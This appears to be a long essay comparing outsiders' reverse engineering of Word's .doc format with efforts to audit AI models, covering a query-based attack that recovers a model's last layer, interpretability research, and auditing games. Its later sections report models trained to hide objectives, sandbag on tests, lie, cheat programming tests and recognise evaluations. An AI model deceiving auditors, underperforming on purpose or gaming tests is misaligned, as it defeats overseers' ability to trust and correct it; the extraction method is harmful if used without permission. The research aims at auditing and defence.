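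OpenOffice's developers also documented some of what they had learned. The British National Archives drew mainly on this documentation for its 2005 record of the .doc format, and warned that the information "should not therefore be regarded as definitive". Its entry for the compound file has the same source and the same warning.

The entry helped archivists recognise a type of file, which takes far less information about the format than a word processor needs. Even so, it contained an error, that the format stayed the same after Word 97, which was still there when the Archives last updated the entry in 2012.

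Carpenter had hoped to find more detail. By July 2005, outsiders had documented Excel far better than Word, and POI's pages on its Word component seemed out of date. Several working parsers existed by then, so much of what outsiders knew about Word was apparently in their programs' code, where an archivist would have struggled to use it.

### Why the format was so complicated

Spolsky, who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, argued on Joel on Software that the company had not made its formats obscure on purpose. He explains that early versions of Excel for Windows had to run comfortably on computers with about one megabyte of memory. The quickest way to load a file was to copy its bytes straight into memory, already arranged as the program used them. Microsoft's programmers also relied on components that Windows supplied, such as the compound file and a format for drawings, which an outsider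 working on another system had to rebuild.

Word's developers saw little reason to make the format easier for anyone else to use, because they assumed that only Word would read and write its files. People who needed to exchange documents could use Rich Text Format, a simpler text-based format that Word had supported almost from the start. Microsoft also kept old features as it added new ones, because leaving the code in took no work. Spolsky thought a rival that wanted to handle every document perfectly would have to repeat thousands of programmer-years of work.

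For most purposes, he advised programmers to avoid working with the format directly. Someone who needed to turn Word documents into PDFs could write a few lines of code that made Word open each file and save it as a PDF. A company whose website ran on Linux could buy one Windows server for the job. This approach depended on Microsoft continuing to supply Word on acceptable terms.

### What the 2008 specification added

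Spolsky seems too harsh in thinking that the documents published in February 2008 would save a programmer at most a few minutes of reverse engineering. McNamara had found even the incomplete Word 97 specification worth following, and Spolsky was writing four months before Microsoft released the much fuller version. His remark makes more sense for a programmer trying to copy Word perfectly than for one who only wants to extract text.

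The fuller specification included rules that outsiders would have had trouble discovering by comparing files. For example, Word has an older and a newer code for the border above a paragraph, and the newer one allows more colours. Microsoft requires programs to write both codes, the older one first. If a program writes only the newer code, versions of Word that recognise only the older one will show no border. An outsider testing with a recent version would see the correct border and have no reason to suspect a problem.

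The specification also gives the default value of each property, which a parser needs because a .doc file records only differences from the defaults. It explains how to calculate the number of bytes to skip when a parser does not support a property, so that the parser can still read the rest of the formatting.

Developers still had to check Microsoft's documentation against real files. Forensics Wiki warns of at least one error in Microsoft's older specification for the compound file. The length of a stream's name is in bytes, but the specification said characters, so a parser that followed it could read too far. One online version of Microsoft's procedure for finding character formatting has a smaller error. It uses the letter *j* for the position of the right run within a page, then looks up the formatting with *i*, which stands for something else. The February 2008 specification describes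 the same step correctly in words.

Some readers wanted more explanation. In April 2008 DIaLOGIKa, a software company working on the open-source translator that Microsoft had started, wrote *A guide to table formatting*, which explains how .doc files store tables and includes an example.

Page layout remained the largest gap. Microsoft itself says the format is unsuitable for documents that must look exactly the same on different devices. The file records settings such as "Keep With Next", but Word calculates where each page ends when it displays or prints the document. Developers who wanted to match Word's page breaks therefore had to keep studying its behaviour. Spolsky doubted that any document could cover all such behaviour in Office unless it contained as much information as the source code. He gave the example of Excel, which reads 1/31 as 31 January of the current year but 1/50 as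 1 January 1950.

### Malware scanners

Antivirus companies needed to detect malicious files, but they did not need to reproduce Word's pages. In July 2008 Microsoft showed them how to use the February specification to detect files that might exploit MS06-060, a Word flaw it had already patched. The flaw involved a structure that stores settings for mail merge, the feature that fills in a letter for each name on a list.

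A scanner first reads the File Information Block to see whether the document uses 0Table or 1Table. It then checks two places in the block that might give the location of the mail-merge structure. If both show a length of zero, the document has no such structure and the check ends. Otherwise, the scanner goes to the structure and examines four of its bytes. Two should be 0 or 1, and the other two should be between 0 and 5. Any other value is invalid, and the scanner should flag the file as suspicious. In Microsoft's example, the third byte was greater than 5.

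With the specification, an antivirus company could write a scanner that checked for the abnormal values anywhere in a file, which could protect people who had not installed the patch. Otherwise, the company might have had to search for byte sequences from malicious files it had already seen, and attackers could change those sequences. Attackers could read the specification too, so the example shows a benefit of disclosure, but not that it made Word users safer overall.

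Outsiders had begun security work on Word documents without waiting for Microsoft. Schwartz's 1997 tools could remove macros from the documents and offered what he called "a little bit virus detection". They could also extract or erase leftover data in the unused parts of a file, which the file's author might not have known was there.

### The legal room for this work

Copyright law gave reverse engineers some protection. Article 6 of the European Union's Software Directive, adopted in 1991, allows a lawful user to decompile a program, or turn its code back into a form people can study, without the owner's permission. This applies only if decompiling is indispensable for making an independently written program work with the original, and if the necessary information is not already readily available. A contract cannot remove this right.

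In the United States, the leading case is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade had taken apart the code of Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court ruled that copying a program in this way was fair use when it was the only way to get at the program's functional parts and the copier had a legitimate reason. But American courts have enforced some licences that forbid reverse engineering.

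People who only saved and compared documents had less need of these rules, since that method does not involve copying or decompiling Word's code. The rules also applied only to software that people already had, and did not oblige Microsoft to supply a specification or a copy of Word.

### Why outsiders succeeded

Outsiders had .doc files to study. Word users sent documents to each other all the time, and anyone with a copy of Word could make as many more as they liked, each designed to answer a particular question about the format. Microsoft withdrew its specification in 1999 but could not stop people from examining documents on their own computers.

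Outsiders also had Word itself, which they could run on an ordinary PC as often as they wanted. They could change a single byte in a document and see the effect within seconds. Microsoft did not have to approve these experiments and had no way of knowing about most of them.

Most importantly, outsiders could usually tell when they were right by comparing a parser's output with Word's. This check covered only what Word displayed, so it would not reveal a border missing in an older version or deleted text left in the file. But it let them settle a huge number of small questions without Microsoft's help.

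It also helped that the format changed only modestly after Word 97, so old discoveries stayed useful. Programmers published their code, which let McNamara build on Schwartz's work and AbiWord build on McNamara's. Many of them also had at least a flawed specification to start from, so their results are not a pure test of what people can learn from files alone.

None of this guaranteed that anyone would do the work. Ackley had access to the same kinds of files and software as the others. POI's appeal for his successor pointed volunteers to Microsoft's own introduction to the format, but the component still had no maintainer.

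## Why model weights cannot be read as a .doc file can

The programmers who decoded .doc had Word files and a copy of Word to test them in. Outsiders can only send text to a closed AI model and study its responses, usually through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model. In 2024, researchers used queries like these alone to recover a small part of some commercial models' weights.

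### What queries revealed about the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploits the way a language model calculates its logits, or scores, for the next token (a fragment of text). Near the end of the calculation, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden vector, which might have 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to produce one logit for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Developers of closed models often keep the vector's length, called the hidden size, secret.

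A small example shows how the logits can reveal this number. Suppose a model's vocabulary has four words and its hidden vector has two numbers, *a* and *b*. The last layer computes the four logits as *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores for the four words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores. The scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B. The scores for any further prompt will also be a mixture of those for A and B, because the model builds all four scores from only two numbers. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden size.

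The collected scores form a matrix *Q* = *WH*, where *W* is the fixed matrix of the last layer and *H* has one hidden vector in each column. The rank of *Q* is at most the hidden size, and equals it if the prompts are varied enough and *W* has no redundant columns.

Real models round their numbers, so one set of scores is never an exact mixture of others. The researchers therefore measured how much each independent direction contributed to the scores and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. GPT-2 Small has a hidden size of 768, but the method gave 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

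Commercial APIs returned the log-probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The researchers gave four unlikely tokens a large bias, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token, and then subtracted the bias from the log-probabilities returned for those four. For example, if the reference token came back at −9 and a token with a bias of 20 came back at −2, that token would be at −22 on the same scale without the bias, or 13 below the reference. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave them the relative logits for one prompt.

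Carlini and colleagues applied the method to five OpenAI models available in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
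| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The matrix recovered for ada and babbage was nearly identical to the real one, apart from an ambiguity that queries cannot remove. In the imaginary model, the hidden vector might hold *c* = *a* + *b* and *d* = *b* instead of *a* and *b*, with a last layer that computes *c* − *d*, *d*, *c* and 2*c* − 3*d*. Every score would be the same, so an outsider could not tell which version the developer had built.

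The last layer is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, it has about 131 million numbers, less than 2% of the total. The hidden size also roughly indicates the size of the whole model. The earlier layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. Earlier work had recovered entire networks almost exactly, but only small ones with a simpler design.

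The attack is now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other defences, refusing any query that both added a bias and asked for log-probabilities, since the combination made the attack about ten times cheaper. Microsoft could not similarly stop people from studying .doc files, because it could not change the copies of Word they already had.

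### Copying a model's behaviour

Outsiders can also distill a model by querying it and training another model to give similar answers. Goyal and colleagues list distillation and the extraction of training data among the risks of API access. The new model may be useful and may compete with the original, but its weights can differ completely, and the people who trained it do not learn how either model works. Similarly, someone who retyped a Word document from the screen would have a usable copy of the text but know nothing more about the .doc format.

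A distilled copy is a poor substitute for the real model for an auditor. It is trained to imitate a collection of the real model's answers, so it may lack a rare fault that did not appear in them.

Terms of service restrict both kinds of study. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden customers to reverse engineer its models or use their output to develop competing models. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights and deleted the data afterwards. They chose those five models because they could not get advance permission for any other commercial model.

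Researchers who test a model's safeguards without permission may lose the account their research depends on, or face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour for good-faith safety research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for this work, provided the researchers followed reasonable rules on disclosure. This would make it safer to study a model through its public interface, but would not let anyone see more of the model.

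### What a weights file contains

Now suppose an outsider has the weights. Developers who publish theirs often use safetensors, an open file format from Hugging Face that is far simpler than .doc. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which lists in plain text each matrix's name, its shape, the type of number it contains, and where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

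An entry might describe a matrix named "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight" that has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and uses two bytes per number. Its size is therefore:

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

If the header is 10,000 bytes long and this matrix comes first, its data starts at byte 10,008. To find the number in the third row and fifth column, a parser skips two full rows and four more numbers, which is (2 × 4,096 + 4) × 2 = 16,392 bytes, so the number starts at byte 26,400. A competent programmer could write the parser in an afternoon, and it would work for every model stored this way.

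In a .doc file, the bytes 35 08 01 turn on bold type because a programmer at Microsoft chose that sequence for bold and wrote code in Word to act on it. The two bytes at one position in a model's weights file might be 00 BD, which stand for −0.03125 in a number format that many models use. No one at an AI company chose that number for that position or decided what it should do.

A model's weights are numbers set by training. They usually start out random. Software gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and slightly changes the weights to reduce the error, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later training rewards answers that the developer prefers, but it also works by adjusting the weights. No one ever writes down the rules that the finished model follows.

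The matrix's name does show that it belongs to the first layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of the text. Engineers designed the model's architecture and can document it or keep it secret, as OpenAI did when it left GPT-4's architecture and size out of the model's technical report. Someone who had a closed model's weights but no description of its architecture would have to work out how to run them.

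But the architecture only specifies how to do the calculation, not whether the model will help someone build a weapon or behave differently during a test. Developers often write guidelines on how they want a model to behave, but the model may not follow them. Microsoft had a specification of .doc that it could withhold, whereas an AI developer has no equivalent description of what its model learned.

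Developers have to investigate their own models for the same reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a long-term research agenda at Anthropic that aimed to fully understand how models work by breaking them into parts and studying how the parts interact. Anthropic would have had little need for this research if its engineers could have looked up how the models work.

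### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues for a comparison with programmers who "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". The work usually requires access to a model's weights or activations, so outsiders mostly do it on open models.

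The neuron, a single unit inside a layer that produces one number, its activation, for each token, is a natural place to start. Early researchers found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore began training additional networks to separate the activations into "features", patterns that each seemed to stand for one concept.

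Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A person would first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. The researchers' diagram suggested that the model did something similar, since a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

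The diagram showed the inner workings of a second network, which the researchers had trained to imitate the model using parts that were easier to inspect. Šekrst and Geld point out that two networks can produce the same outputs by different means, so this substitute might not work the way the original does. The swap is better evidence because it changed the original model's answer. But it tested only one step in producing one answer, and each diagram took people a lot of work.

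### Turning activations into sentences

A more recent method produces explanations in English and needs much less human work for each one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a short description of it. The other, which keeps only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.

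Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. It also penalizes the describing copy for drifting from readable English, because the two copies might otherwise settle on a code that no person could understand. A reconstruction scores 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. A first round of training on summaries written by another model gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

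The researchers tested some of the explanations by changing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was already preparing to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

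The method also helped Anthropic diagnose a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language well before the model wrote anything in it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led staff to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An auditor with only the weights might have obtained these explanations, but would have needed the training data to find the cause.

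Some explanations are wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, the describing copy might name a king the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were false, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also warns that such explanations can be incomplete or inaccurate.

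Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection. A good reconstruction shows that a sentence contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the sentence correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark can lead a reader to the right book while giving little idea of what the book argues.

Their objection matters most for claims that no one can check directly. Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These signs were more common in test transcripts than in conversations with real users, and less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. Something in the model therefore differs between the two settings. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, the model might be responding to artificial wording or a familiar test layout, which would produce the same pattern without any belief about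 being tested.

People outside the field could easily miss the difference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could then treat an explanation as testimony, or treat the lack of a suspicious explanation as proof that a model is safe.

Other researchers have tested the method on cases where the right answer is known in advance. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how these models' activations differed from those of the original models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether the explanations reveal a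 writer's native language when the model can't or won't state it, using English essays by writers from nine native-language groups.

These results are encouraging, but they come from small open models and simple secrets. An auditor of a closed model would also need the developer's help, because the standard method requires modified copies of that model, and Anthropic has released trained copies only for open models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* found that a small, separate model could decode activations from larger models better than tools built from those models. If this holds more widely, an auditor might need only the closed model's activations.

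### Reading individual neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too soon. The evidence against them had once seemed strong. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, when Anthropic researchers graded the interpretability of neurons in a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median score was 0.

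Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to neurons whose job expands gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think it had two unrelated jobs.

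These percentages are rough. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses to include.

In a follow-up from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only some groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mostly on relatively few neurons to process any one token.

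They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. From these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though this is fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair.

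Two researchers at Anthropic reached similar conclusions using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

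The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is closer to what auditors do. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. For detecting harmful text, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose, though better than a keyword search. The study also examined methods for making a model forget hazardous information about cyberattacks, most of which seemed to hide the information rather than remove it. An auditor who only asked such a model questions could wrongly conclude that it lacked the information.

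*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports less tidy results. It repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models of different sizes. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire had tested, counting a group of always-active neurons raised the share kept from about 8% to about 18%.

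According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate may contradict the essay less than it seems to, because a researcher could know what most neurons respond to and still have little idea how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

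It is also unclear how well the findings apply to closed models. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the work should apply to closed models, but notes that outsiders cannot tell because companies do not publish the architectures of their best models.

### Whether this counts as reverse engineering

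Interpretability is arguably reverse engineering in the same sense as the work on .doc. A programmer who thought a byte controlled bold type could change it and reopen the document in Word. Similarly, the researchers who thought a feature stood for Texas replaced it and asked the model the question again. Anyone with an open model can repeat such experiments as often as they like, without telling the developer. They can also see every intermediate number in the model's calculation, whereas most people who compared Word documents did not see what happened inside Word.

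The results can also support useful predictions. Goodfire's agents used their descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if the descriptions were only plausible labels for random patterns.

The main weakness of the comparison is that researchers have no complete test of whether their explanation of a model is right. A programmer could run a whole document through a parser and compare the result with what Word showed. The equivalent for a model would be to write out an explanation of how it works, run that explanation in place of the model, and check that it behaves the same on any input. None of the work described here comes close to that for a large model. The scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for reconstructed activations and 73% for simulated neurons measure success on small parts of a model, and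 errors across many parts could add up.

Microsoft's specification eventually listed the structures in a .doc file, so a programmer could in principle work through them all. Researchers have no such list for a model's behaviours, so someone who has explained a hundred of them does not know how many others there are, or which appear only after an unusual prompt. The test for .doc also had gaps, but it covered most of what users cared about.

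An auditor may not need a complete explanation of a model, just as a malware scanner did not need to understand a whole Word document. One hidden behaviour, confirmed by experiment, can be enough to show that a developer's claim is false. Showing that a model has no hidden behaviours is much harder, and current methods cannot do it even with full access to the weights.

Lindsey says that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from seeking full understanding and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not write down. One reason for the shift is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing the steps in its chain of thought. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's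 chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors who can read only what such models write may therefore miss more of the reasoning behind the models' actions.

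## What experiments show about the value of deeper access

Programmers who were unsure about a .doc file could check it against Word. Researchers testing how well auditors work also need a known right answer, so they use models whose faults they have measured or planted themselves. They can then vary what an auditor sees and measure how much each addition helps.

### Comparing access, data and computing power

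Goyal and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They varied the auditor's access to a model together with the amount of data and computing power, because an auditor who cannot get one of these might make up for it with more of another.

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, in place of an auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. The next level added the logits or probabilities behind the output. Further levels added activations from the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers also varied the amount of data, measured by the number of queries, and the computing power, measured by the size of the probe. They ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times with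 different random choices.

They could then look for combinations that did equally well. Suppose a probe with 1,000 queries and no hidden layers scored the same as one with 100 queries and one hidden layer. If a company refused to show an auditor that layer, the auditor could ask for ten times as many queries instead. Goyal and colleagues call this an exchange rate. Their scores are minimums, since a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

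### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, on artificial data. For each one, the probe had to estimate the fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a lending model gives one group an average approval score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15.

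More access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. With four queries, the smallest number tested, each average is based on two cases. An auditor can improve these averages by asking about more cases, and looking inside the model adds little.

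### Falsified responses

In the second task, the auditor sends a query, and the developer either reports the model's real response or cheats by substituting the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the substitutions hard to spot by choosing similar inputs that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

The probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the model's yes-or-no output, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it.

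The logit raised the score by an average of 0.08, and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retained input details that later layers had lost. These gains bring the average score to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very little data. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

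The imaginary developer was also fairly careless, because it sent the real activations for the substituted input, which did not match the auditor's query. A more determined developer might invent activations that did match. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single output, but an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe to detect it. An auditor who could run the model from its weights would avoid much of the problem, since the developer could not swap the responses. The auditor would still have to confirm that these were the weights of the model customers use.

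### Lies by language models

For the third task, the researchers used four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

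The average AUROC scores show how far data could replace access:

| Transcripts for training | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one of the model's hidden layers did slightly better than a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts with access to none. The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added at most 0.01 to the score. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

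The benefit also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so full access could add much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the one model where deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing layers. A regulator that based its access rules on Gemma might therefore require too little access to other models.

Even a detector with a very high AUROC can give an auditor many false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.99, a detector might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, it would flag about 50 honest replies for every lie it caught.

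The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a model denied knowing an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, similar pressure led the model to choose a different answer from the one it would normally give. On that test, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds.

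Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. Auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better estimate than 0.99 of how the probes would perform in a real audit.

### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers use a probe to answer one narrow question. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested human auditors on a more open-ended problem. They gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find out what was wrong with it.

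The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. The researchers had taught the model about dozens of supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, and trained it to exploit them and hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference in results to access, since the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data and the team that failed had only an API. This is striking evidence for deeper access, but it comes from one model and only one team without that access. It also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws.

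In July 2025, Anthropic repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor, giving it tools to chat with the model, examine its activations and search its training data. According to Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success, so access to the weights alone might not have been enough. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have improved its results.

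Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the open Llama 3.3 70B and tried two black-box tricks on it. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and they had it complete a description of an AI assistant that was behaving strangely. On the original model, these tricks had revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively. On the rebuilt model, they revealed almost nothing once the researchers had trained it to conceal its objective.

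The researchers did find an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the flaws. But they already knew what to look for, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

### When full access was not enough

Deeper access helped much less in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with partners in 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two.

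The auditors had the weights from the start. In the first phase they spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations, but they were not allowed to train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident about deploying was a sandbagger.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct example of a test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the auditors ran out of time to try it on every task. This training also sometimes improved the honest models, so a better score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

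The probes flagged one of the sandbaggers in the first phase, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. The other team had deliberately given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might confuse the probes. Taylor and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to estimate how often such methods would work, since it included only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

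In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which was a black-box method. In this method, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

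Tools that used activations helped on some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

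The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool that read the model's activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable auditor might get more from the same tools.

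Ordinary customer access may still not be enough. The best black-box tools controlled exactly how the model's text began or removed the usual chat format, and a closed model's public interface may not allow this.

### Models that recognise tests

An auditor may also get misleading results if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They call it verbalised if the model mentions the test in its answer or chain of thought, and unverbalised if the only signs of it are internal.

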